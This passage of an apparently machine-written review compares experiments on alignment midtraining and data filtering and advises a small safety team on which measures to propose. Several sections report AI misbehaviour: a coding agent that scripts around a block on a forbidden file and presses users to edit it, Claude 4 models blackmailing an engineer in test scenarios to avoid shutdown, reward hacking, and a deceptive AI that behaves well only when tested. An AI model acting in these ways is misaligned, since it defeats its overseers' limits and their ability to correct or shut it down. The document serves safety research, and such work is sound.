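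| Good documents in midtraining only | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 |
| Good documents after midtraining | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 |

Tice and colleagues call an average loss of two to four points minor. A pretraining team would look at the individual tests, where the version with documents throughout training lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA, and the two late versions lost six on MMLU. By comparison, EleutherAI's strict biology filter lowered MMLU by less than two points. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since each version was a single training run of about 20,000 H100 hours, and the order of the training text also changed. The ordinary web text had also been tuned for several of these tests, including MMLU, ARC-Easy and PIQA, so almost any addition would probably lower those scores. This explanation is reasonable, but a small team would have to show that it holds for its own company's training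 mix before anyone agreed to the change.

### Narrow harmful fine-tuning

O'Brien reports that documents about good AIs did not help against emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned their models on collections of risky advice, which can make a well-behaved model behave badly in general. The documents changed how the models responded, but in no consistent direction.

This is a serious gap, because helping a model resist turning bad in later training is one of the main things a developer would want the documents to do. The persona account may explain it. OpenAI traced emergent misalignment in its own models to pretraining text about people such as war criminals and misogynists. If harmful fine-tuning brings out a human villain, documents about AIs may target the wrong character. Alternatively, the test may have been too noisy to show a difference.

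Either way, the failure matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward bad behaviour by accident. O'Brien and his colleagues have since tried training models on documents that explain in advance the misbehaviour that may occur during training, so that a model's character need not change when it happens. He called the early results modestly positive and said the method was not ready for production.

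The rest of the evidence is also limited. Models of 6.9 billion parameters cannot use tools or carry out long tasks, so the researchers could only ask them to pick one of two actions. They used their computing power on several weak models to compare more kinds of text. They warn against concluding that the method alone makes a system safe.

### Whether post-training matters far more

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had its own reason to consider the hypothesis. Some readers complained that by publishing stories about misaligned AI, the group might cause the very thing it warned of. Its answer came in June 2025, in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. (Geodesic's questions include some drawn from *AI 2027*, among them the one about the AI that designs its successor.)

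The group argues that pretraining influences a model's values less than post-training does. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful, harmless and honest assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, rather than like a robot from a film. It also seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which is uncommon in internet text. When Claude misbehaves, for instance by flattering users, the cause is more often behavior that post-training rewarded than something in the pretraining text.

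The group also expects post-training to become more important. As developers run out of new text, they increasingly train models by having them attempt hard problems in coding, mathematics and computer use. This could teach a model to care about success above all. The group gives the example of a coding agent at Replit, a software company, which changed a file it had been instructed not to change because that was the easiest way to finish its task. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, and then tried to persuade users to edit the file themselves. This behaviour can be explained without any influence from stories about robots. Citing an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the group predicted that such training would grow from between 1% and 10% of computing power to about half by 2026. It admits that it knows of no formal argument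 that training with a larger share of compute shapes a larger share of a model's values.

The group cites a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained one copy of Claude on invented articles reporting that Claude constantly hacks its rewards, and another on articles reporting that it never does. The first copy hacked more often on a difficult task. But almost any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the tendency, though one method left a slight increase. The group adds that the researchers used these articles in fine-tuning, where they stood out far more than they would in ordinary pretraining data.

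Geodesic's experiment put the documents into pretraining, and the difference between versions survived standard fine-tuning and preference tuning. Removing ordinary, scattered discussion of AI also changed the base model's choices, so text does not have to stand out to have an effect. But the experiment did not include reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that the AI Futures Project expects to matter most, and its safety examples were about other subjects.

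Another sceptic put the same argument in rough numbers, using an imagined model with only two characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment in pretraining might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds, whereas post-training applies vastly more pressure than that. Tice and colleagues' figures allow a crude check. If a model picks the misaligned action with probability p, its odds of doing so are p ÷ (1 − p), and the effect of a measure in bits is:

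log₂ (odds without the measure ÷ odds with the measure)

Going from 45% to 9% reduces the odds from 0.82 to 0.099, a factor of about 8, or 3 bits. Removing discussion of AI shifted the odds by 0.9 bits, and adding bad documents shifted them by about a third of a bit in the wrong direction. After post-training, the gap between 34% and 9% was still 2.4 bits. The sceptic's guess for the size of the pretraining effect was therefore about right, but this particular post-training did not overwhelm it. Quiz answers only roughly measure how much weight a model gives to a character, and post-training that targeted the same behaviour might have closed the gap.

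A model's starting point might matter even if later training is much stronger. Tice and colleagues worry that a model could acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognise that it is in training, and behave well to protect that goal. Further training would then reward the pretence. A model that begins post-training with good habits may be less likely to acquire such a goal. They did not test this, and say that researchers understand little about how goals form in language models.

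A reader of the AI Futures Project's reply objected that post-training can't cover every situation, and that a model in an unfamiliar one may fall back on characters it learned before post-training. The reader thought this might explain why some chatbots encourage users' delusions, as flatterers do in literature. The group's explanation, that post-training rewarded flattery, also fits this behaviour, so we can't tell from this example which is right.

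The two sides disagree less than it seems about what a developer should do. The AI Futures Project says self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news if real, because developers could use the same mechanism to make AIs behave well. They could also leave stories of misalignment out of the training data, which is far more practical than asking everyone to stop writing them. Scott Alexander, who worked on the reply, later gave a $5,000 grant to a project that produces stories about well-behaved AIs, and Geodesic used hundreds of thousands of those stories in some of its midtraining experiments. O'Brien thinks the phenomenon is real but is unsure whether it is among the most important risks. The AI Futures Project is firmest that a developer should not be relying on the details of its pretraining text when it switches on a system far more capable than people. A company with no better plan may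 be relying on them even if it doesn't intend to.

### Stories that fit a deceptive AI equally well

A different objection accepts that the documents work and questions what they teach. A story about an AI that behaves well could be about an honest AI. It could equally be about a deceptive one that has not yet seen its chance. If pretraining resembles reasoning from evidence, as some researchers think it roughly does, then the model's balance between the two characters changes according to Bayes' rule:

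odds of honest over deceptive, after reading = odds before × P(text | honest) ÷ P(text | deceptive)

If both characters would behave the same way throughout the text, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change. The model would learn that AIs behave well in the situations described, but not what they would do if they could get away with behaving badly.

One enthusiast for the method replied that developers can choose stories in which an honest AI and a deceptive one would act differently, about AIs that people stopped testing long ago and that have not taken over despite many chances. Suppose a deceptive AI would take its chance in 10% of such stories. Each story without a betrayal then multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 1 ÷ 0.9, and 44 of them raise the odds about a hundredfold. The real gain would be much smaller, because a few language models write all the stories,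 so they are hardly independent evidence. The enthusiast also argued that many of Geodesic's documents were factual in style, so a reader who suspected deception would have to suppose that the AI had fooled every safety measure as well as its users. In fiction, a writer who gives a character a hidden plan normally reveals it before the end.

The critic accepted that this works against a deceptive AI that acts at random moments, but not against one that acts only when it is convinced that nobody is testing it. The more careful AI would behave perfectly in every story a developer could write, because a model can always treat a story in its training data as another test. The probability of betrayal in the formula is then zero, so the odds do not change. The critic also asked why a model that could no longer tell the two characters apart would settle on the honest one. The enthusiast answered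 that waiting too long is risky for a deceptive AI, since methods for reading a model's internal workings keep improving and a rival AI might act first, but neither side supported its argument with an experiment.

This dispute is a reason to use the narrow filter and the good documents together. A model that deceives carefully needs to tell tests from real use, and Westover's filter removes some of the knowledge that would help it do so. Geodesic's questions cannot show whether either measure works against such a model, because an honest model and one pretending to be honest would choose the same answers. To find out, researchers would have to give a model real opportunities to misbehave in a setting it believed was unmonitored. A model with 6.9 billion parameters cannot handle tasks long enough for the result to mean much.

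## Whether alignment midtraining survives the rest of training

Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AIs changed a model's answers to quiz questions, and much of the change lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Geodesic did not test whether it lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage that the AI Futures Project expects to matter most. Other researchers have since included that stage, using larger models, and their results conflict. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents made Anthropic's models much less likely to blackmail people in tests, and that the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), 164 contrary examples mostly undid the effect.

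### From a specification to a trained model

Alignment midtraining is an attempt to prepare a model for situations that its post-training examples leave out, by having it first read about how an AI should behave and why. The published recipes differ in detail but have five steps in common:

1. The team writes a specification, which sets out the rules, facts or values the model should absorb. Anthropic uses its constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave.
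2. A language model writes thousands of documents that fit the specification, such as news reports, textbook chapters, office memos and stories.
3. A model reviews the drafts, rewrites them and, in some recipes, rejects those that get the specification wrong.
4. The developer trains the base model on the documents, usually mixed with ordinary text.
5. The developer post-trains the model.

The second step is hard because a language model asked for thousands of documents tends to repeat itself. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, split these into several thousand subtypes, and write several documents for each subtype. A new copy of Claude then revised each draft. Kutasov and colleagues also told Claude to leave out dates, named experts and invented facts about the world, and to make some documents neutral about the constitution or critical of it.

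Baines and colleagues paired each of 36 subject areas with each of 68 types of document. A model planned the titles and audiences without seeing the rules that the documents would teach, so its plan could not reveal them. Four models, including the planner, then wrote the text with access to the rules, and a judge kept a document only if it passed five checks, such as stating the rule correctly and adding no criteria of its own. A program also discarded near-duplicates and any document that copied twelve consecutive words of the rules. These filters left 94,733 of 117,501 documents.

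A ten-person team could do the first three steps by itself and the fourth on a copy of the base model. The post-training team is responsible for the fifth step, and the experiments' results differ mostly on what happens there.

### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic began this work after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training was too narrow because it consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In their view, when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

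To change the model's default behaviour, researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, then on ordinary conversations. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents discussing the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the collection reached about 350 million tokens.

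Some of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", such as by having it set boundaries or stay calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

For the reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, then on one of three things: ordinary fine-tuning data, examples of harmless behaviour, or conversations about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks chosen to encourage harmlessness. The three trained on the documents kept their lead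 over the first, and the researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

The reinforcement learning in that experiment rewarded much the same conduct that the documents described. Most commercial reinforcement learning rewards success at programming, mathematics and similar work, which may push a model in other directions. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They have used these methods on every production Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but they also changed other parts of the training, so the documents may not be the only cause.

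In the same paper, Kutasov and colleagues also tested cheaper changes to post-training. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, some 30 million tokens, in which the assistant resists a temptation much like those in the tests. Average misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. About 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although the AI itself faced no temptation in them.

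The advice conversations worked only because Claude had rewritten every answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%. The conversations total three million tokens, about a hundredth the size of the largest document collection, so they are well within a small team's means. But they go into post-training, and the ten would need the post-training team's permission to add them.

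### Documents that change how a model reads its examples

Chloe Li, Nevan Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on open-weight models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Three of them, including Kutasov, also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two papers are not independent. The method first trains a model on documents about its specification, then fine-tunes it on examples of the desired conduct. Because the examples don't explain why the assistant behaves as it does, the documents are meant to provide the reason and so help the model apply the conduct correctly to new cases.

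Baines and colleagues retested the published models from this work on the same kind of blackmail and sabotage scenarios. The table gives the rate of misaligned behaviour that Li, Wichers and colleagues reported, with the retested rate in brackets.

| Model | Neither documents nor examples | Examples only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
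| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

The main result holds up. The documents made a very large difference on Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 the examples alone produced nearly all of the effect. In the retest, the documents lowered Qwen3's rate by only three points.

Baines and colleagues then checked whether documents really change what a model learns from its examples, as the method assumes. In this experiment, the examples showed an assistant that likes cream cheese. One set of documents connected the liking to affordability and another to America, and the question was whether the model would come to favour affordable or American things in general. A simple comparison can mislead, because reading about America might make a model more pro-American without any examples. They therefore trained four versions of each model and calculated:

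T(documents and examples) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T is the strength of the trait, such as favouring America. If the documents and the examples each add a fixed amount to T, the sum is zero. The sum is positive only if the documents have a larger effect when examples follow them.

Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was +0.20, for affordability in Mistral Nemo, which showed no effect for America. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the data and the scoring, which might explain differences from the original. But a method that works in half of the cases, with no evident pattern, would need testing on each new model.

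### Documents against conversations

To give a model a value, a developer could also write conversations that express it, which fit more easily into existing post-training. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents with training on conversations by turning each document into a question and an answer with the same content. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it, but the gap was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas training a model to state an unfamiliar fact in conversation may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

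Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, made a similar comparison using compassion towards animals, a value that developers seldom train for. They expected its effects to be easier to isolate because other alignment data would not interfere. A language model wrote about 3,000 institutional reports and similar documents that associated AI assistants with concern for animal welfare without telling the reader to care about it. The comparison set was about as many questions with compassionate answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small published model, on each set separately and gave both versions 26 questions, such as problems in farming or wildlife management. Another model marked the answers.

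| Later training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on the documents gave a large initial lead, which disappeared after 5,000 post-training examples unrelated to animals. That is a tiny amount of post-training, but the documents were also few, at about 5 million tokens in total. Brazilek and Tidmarsh do not know how the result would change if both amounts were larger.

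The comparison is also uneven because the version trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the version trained on conversations, where only the assistant's words count. Oddly, the conversation version's score also rose by eleven points during training on unrelated material. Ordinary instruction examples had also raised an untouched base model's score from 10% to between 17% and 20%, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. Kutasov and colleagues kept the content the same in both formats, so their comparison is better evidence about format.

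Documents that connected compassion with being an AI assistant worked better than documents about animal welfare in general. Which AI model wrote the documents also mattered, even when the instructions were identical. Training on documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast, though Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only one model on each writer's documents.

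Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effects of their documents may have lasted less well than those of Geodesic's because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Geodesic started from a base model.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI tested whether Geodesic's result would hold for a commercial model with commercial post-training. It started with a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, that had finished ordinary pretraining. It trained one version on 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. It did not mix ordinary text into the documents.

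All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have hidden or magnified the effect of the documents. The three versions did equally well on tests of science and programming, so the documents caused no visible loss of ability at this scale, unlike in Geodesic's experiment.

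The results depended on how closely a test resembled the documents:

| Kind of test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Geodesic | An AI has a chance to gain power and picks one of two actions | Good documents best, bad documents worst, with smaller gaps than Geodesic found |
| Conversations, seven tests | A model must choose whether to blackmail somebody who threatens to replace it | Both kinds of document did as well as no documents, or better |
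| Agent tests, two groups | A programming task that a model can pass only by cheating | No significant difference on average |

Even on the quiz, the gap was smaller on questions drawn from textbooks, which are further from the documents' subject matter. All three versions also gave the aligned answer far more often than Geodesic's models had, which left less room for improvement.

The documents made a substantial difference on two of the seven conversation tests. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best on the blackmail test, while the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best on a set of hard trade-offs about people's long-term wellbeing. The agent tests were just as mixed. The documents about well-behaved AIs gave the best results on the tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and the worst on checking a long document. Each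 version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

Reinforcement learning improved behaviour on every conversation test except blackmail, and outside the quiz it had a larger effect than the documents did. This training rewarded ability and not good conduct, yet it did not wear away alignment as the AI Futures Project's example of a coding agent might suggest.

OpenAI has no good explanation for why documents about bad AIs sometimes helped. It guesses that either kind of document makes alignment failures more familiar to the model, so the model learns better habits faster during reinforcement learning. This resembles the finding of Li, Chen and colleagues that training on toxic text made toxicity easier to remove. It also fits the argument that a model needs to have read about reward hacking to understand it.

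OpenAI calls the results preliminary and lists several reasons why they might not generalise. It tested only one kind of document, stories and articles about AIs choosing between two actions, and more than 340 million tokens might be necessary. Models that have read a lot about AI misbehaviour might also be better at noticing a test, and behave well only for that reason. OpenAI did not measure this, so even the improvements on the blackmail test may be due to models recognising the test.

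### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, tested the method in an invented world so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. In this world, AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Under a charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew that has sailed least that year, and three further rules break ties. The charter has no rule about price, whereas a clerk who wants to maximise profit picks the cheapest crew.

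The largest model in the experiment was GLM-4.5-Air, a published model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on documents about clerks who follow the charter, a second on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on only ordinary text. All three then went through general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples of voyage assignments. In these examples, the cheapest crew was always the one the charter called for, so the examples fit both motives. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two motives lead to different crews.

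Two further experiments replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases that revealed a motive. Each table cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unusable.

| What the model read in midtraining | No revealing examples | 164 examples favour the cheapest crew | 164 examples favour the charter |
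|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit documents | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

With no revealing examples, the documents determined how the model behaved, but a few contrary examples cut the share of charter choices from 90% to 13%. When Baines and colleagues used more documents, raising the midtraining total from 190 million tokens to a billion, the share after the contrary examples rose only to 17%.

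The contrary examples were stronger evidence than their 2% share of the data suggests. The other 98% carried no information about motive, so all the evidence about motive contradicted the documents. In a further test, the researchers used 10% of examples for each motive and 80% that fitted both. This also removed most of the documents' effect, so evenly split evidence can weaken it too.

The table also shows that the documents did not always lose their influence. Baines and colleagues write that the contrary examples reversed the preference in both directions, but the model that had read profit documents still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's. The bits calculation from Geodesic's results is a fairer comparison because it measures each model against the one that read only ordinary text. Contrary examples reduced the effect of the charter documents from 3.9 bits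 to 1.5, but reduced that of the profit documents only from 3.2 bits to 3.1. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, however, the profit documents lost most of their effect. Each figure comes from a single training run.

A team that checked whether its documents had worked by asking the model about its values would have missed this change. The charter model with 164 contrary examples knew the charter as well as the one without them, recited it as readily and was about as likely to say that it preferred rules to profit. Only the voyages showed that it now picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions but looked normal in conversation.

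Baines and colleagues also repeated the test on the Qwen models with the method of Li, Wichers and colleagues, in which most of the examples actively supported the documents. When 2% of the examples contradicted the documents, Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%, less than half the 65% of a model not trained on the documents. When 20% did, misbehaviour reached 67%, the level of a model with no alignment training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the examples were contrary.

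The original paper described midtraining as robust to contrary examples. But one of its charts starts at about 50% misbehaviour for Qwen2.5 with no contrary examples, while another gives 5% for the same condition. Baines and colleagues measured 3% and 6%, so they think the 50% starting point left little room for the rate to rise and made the method look more robust than it is.

### Rules that the examples left out

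Alignment midtraining would be most valuable if it taught behavior that the developer never demonstrates. To test this, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but examples that demonstrated only five. The examples left out the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-break based on how often a crew had been passed over. This time every example followed the charter, and both models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had been trained on the documents.

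On voyages that depended on the two missing rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 26% to 37%. These are real gains, but a developer could hardly rely on a model that follows an important rule about half the time.

Some of the gain came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through a particular assignment, and the rest only described the rule. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with more descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In another test, with a 12-billion-parameter model and examples that fitted both motives, documents with worked cases raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, and descriptions alone raised it to 37%. A team that writes such documents should therefore include worked cases. But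 the dependence on worked cases weakens the hope that documents can teach conduct that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

A second invented setting gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that used four of eight rules. Adding more examples made the models use those four rules more often and the other four less. In the largest model, use of the other four fell from about 75% to 50%, perhaps because none of the examples used them.

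Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the charter documents further. The researchers added the changes from midtraining directly to the published, already post-trained version of a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, they report a 34% uplift in charter-following. When the model instead learned the task by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning, the uplift was 8%, and both it and the comparison model came to prefer the cheapest crew. When it did write out its reasoning, the documents gave a moderate improvement that shrank slightly during training. The model often used the charter's rules to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

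The assignments rewarded the two motives equally, so the training did not directly penalise the charter. A likely explanation, though still a guess, is that comparing prices is easier to learn than applying a series of rules, and reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward most easily. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

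### What might reconcile the results

The experiments differ in what the later training taught, and this probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else.

| Study | Later training | Effect of the documents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewarded harmless conduct, as the documents encouraged | Lasted |
| OpenAI | Taught mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training | Clear on the quiz, mixed in conversation, absent on average in agent tests |
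| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Taught unrelated instructions | Lead over question-and-answer pairs gone after 5,000 examples |
| Baines and colleagues | Included a few examples that contradicted the documents | Mostly lost, except for the profit documents in the largest model |

The documents' effects last when later training reinforces them, fade when it doesn't address them, and mostly disappear when it contradicts them. Cho and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Baines and colleagues, similarly found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but less when the model was under pressure or faced a conflict. This is a problem for a careless company, whose post-training data is likely to contain some examples that reward cutting corners. Nobody has looked for these examples, and the ten have no authority to remove them.

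The content of the documents may also matter. OpenAI used documents about AIs in general that face a choice between two actions. Anthropic's documents describe a particular character, Claude, and explain why it acts as it does, and Anthropic then fine-tuned the model to be that character. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also got better results when their documents were about AI assistants. Nobody has trained a model on Anthropic's kind of document and then put it through OpenAI's post-training, which would test this explanation most directly.

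Anthropic's and OpenAI's results conflict somewhat less than they seem to. Anthropic's best-known result is a drop in blackmail, which is also one of the two conversation tests on which OpenAI's documents made a substantial difference. Anthropic also chose a test on which its model behaved very badly to begin with, whereas OpenAI's model had little room to improve on the quiz because it already behaved well most of the time.

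The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents and Anthropic up to about 350 million, and in the voyage experiment a fivefold increase made little difference. A model can be too small for the documents to work, since they had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, but the main experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI used much more capable models. The timing could still matter. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only in midtraining protected a model against manipulation by users but did not change its values, while comments present from the start of training both protected the model and changed its values.

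It is also unclear why documents about bad AIs improved behaviour in some of OpenAI's tests, or why GLM-4.5-Air held on to the profit motive much better than the charter. Nor is it clear why documents helped a model follow undemonstrated charter rules while fine-tuning made it abandon undemonstrated Python rules. Anthropic's stories also improved conduct they never demonstrated, since they reduced blackmail without mentioning it. Perhaps a model can infer from a generally decent character that it should not blackmail anyone, but cannot infer from it how to break a tie between two crews.

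The results on reinforcement learning are the hardest to interpret because the three teams that used it changed the documents, the model and the rewards all at once. A researcher could separate these effects by training copies of one model with and without the same documents, then putting each pair through reinforcement learning that rewards good conduct, rewards only success, or gives rewards that the model can earn by cheating. Baines and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning. They note that they based their recipe on what developers have published, and that the leading companies may have better methods.

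## Choosing and testing a set of measures with ten people

A company will not postpone a training run until researchers agree about midtraining, so its safety team has to choose measures using the evidence it has. Suppose ten people control 1% of their company's computing power, and a large pretraining run starts in three months. As in the earlier cost estimates, the model will have 100 billion active parameters, train on 15 trillion tokens and use a tenth of the company's computing power for the year. Over three months, the team's share is about 2.5% of the computing power the run will use, and every filter, trial model and test has to fit within it.

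The team has less than three months for measures that change the pretraining text, because the people who assemble it must finish before the run begins. If they finish four weeks ahead, the team has about nine weeks.

### Deadlines decide the order

The ten people worry most about misalignment, but they should deal with misuse first, because the weapons filter has the earliest deadline and a team that misses it must wait until the company pretrains again. The documents about good conduct can wait for midtraining, which gives the team six more weeks to prepare and test them if pretraining lasts about as long as Olmo 3's did.

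Next, the team should ask whether the company will publish the weights. The pretraining filter is more urgent if it will, because users of published weights can remove most other safeguards. If the weights stay private, the filter is only a second layer of protection. In this example, management has not decided, so the team should plan for publication, because the company can add a monitor after training but cannot add a pretraining filter then.

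The team then has to find out whose permission each measure needs, which may take a while. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay about the ten employees warned that a company might deliberately stop its teams from sharing information. Another replied that communication is normally poor in any fast-moving organisation with a thousand or more people, even when nobody tries to restrict it. One of the ten should spend the first weeks learning who decides what goes into the pretraining collection, the midtraining mix and the post-training examples, and the deadline for changing each.

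The team can also get permission for only a limited number of changes. According to Redwood Research, the most efficient bargain between a developer and its worried staff is for the developer to accept changes up to some total cost and let the staff choose them. That works best for people who can credibly threaten to leave, and ten employees whom the company barely tolerates have less bargaining power. They should assume that each team they ask will agree to only one request, and choose it carefully.

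### The candidates compared

In the table, "controlled" means that researchers compared models with and without the measure. "Repeated" means that a second paper found an effect in the same direction, although sometimes the same people worked on both. The compute figures are shares of the main run's compute and exclude testing.

| Measure | Compute | Permission needed | Risk addressed | Largest model tested (parameters) | Strength of evidence |
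|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete documents about weapons | 0.01% to 0.13% | Pretraining data team | Misuse | 6.9 billion, by EleutherAI | Controlled and repeated |
| Mask or remove single words | About 0.15% | Data team and training engineers | Misuse | 1.8 billion, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Controlled and repeated |
| Suppress a subject during pretraining | About 2% | Data team and training engineers | Misuse | 1 billion | Controlled once |
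| Confine a subject to removable parameters | Small, but needs new code | Data team and training engineers | Misuse | 5 billion | Controlled and repeated |
| Delete hacking text after pretraining | Undisclosed | Midtraining and reinforcement-learning teams | Misuse | 2.8 trillion, about 104 billion active, by Moonshot AI | Company claim only |
| Delete text on subverting safety measures | Little, if the weapons filter exists | Data team | Misalignment | Small models | Controlled once for knowledge, argument only for conduct |
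| Delete discussion of AI in general | Under 0.01% | Data team | Misalignment | 6.9 billion, by Tice and colleagues | Controlled once |
| Keep some toxic text | None | Data team | Misuse | 1 billion | Controlled once |
| Mark text as good or bad | About 0.04% | Data team, and everyone who builds on the model | Misuse | 1 billion | Controlled and repeated |
| Rewrite harmful pages | About 0.9% | Data team | Misuse | 1.7 billion, by Maini and colleagues | Controlled and repeated |
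| Insert persona comments from the first token | Under 0.1% | Data team and post-training team | Both | 3 billion | Controlled once |
| Add documents about good conduct in midtraining | About 0.02% | Midtraining team | Misalignment | About 110 billion | Controlled and repeated, with conflicting results |
| Add ethical advice conversations | Negligible | Post-training team | Misalignment | Claude Sonnet 4, size undisclosed | Controlled once |

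The team has enough compute for most of these measures but lacks permission for several. The evidence is also weaker for larger models. Every filtering experiment with a matched comparison used a model far smaller than the one this company is about to train, and the only evidence for the largest model in the table is its developer's own test. The team should therefore favour measures that do little harm if they don't work at full size.

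### What to ask for, and what to drop

The ten-person team should ask the pretraining data team for a filter that removes documents about weapons biology, using a word list and then a small classifier. The filter can reuse published labels, produces an ordinary set of files, and deletes about 1% of documents at a moderate threshold. The ten-person team should also offer replacement text from the company's spare pool, so that the dataset stays the same size.

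The team's first job is to make the classifier run efficiently. Judged by the count of operations, even a filter that reads everything takes about 5% of the team's budget, but at the speed of EleutherAI's filtering run it would take between 40% and 80%. Coding agents could help with the programming, though perhaps not with this part. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, had no trouble running and monitoring his training jobs, but that its safeguards flagged requests for ambitious optimisation of the underlying software.

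The team can add a second word list and classifier to the same program to remove text about subverting safety measures. Chen and colleagues similarly suggested that developers filter out research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AIs. Only argument supports the claim that this changes a model's behavior, but the amount of text is tiny. If the data team objects to the extra list, the ten should drop it at once to protect the weapons filter.

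If the data team refuses both, the ten could ask to score the documents anyway and store the scores. That would require no work from the data team, and the company could filter its next collection without starting over. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay suggested looking for safety measures that also make the product better. For instance, a program that reads the whole collection could report spam or personal information to the data team, which would give the team its own reason to run it.

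The ten should ask the midtraining team for space for about 340 million tokens of documents about how the company's own assistant behaves and why. They can prepare these on a saved copy and withdraw them if the results are bad. They should also ask the post-training team for about 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gives good ethical advice. This second request is small but important, because the effect of the documents depended on whether later training supported them.

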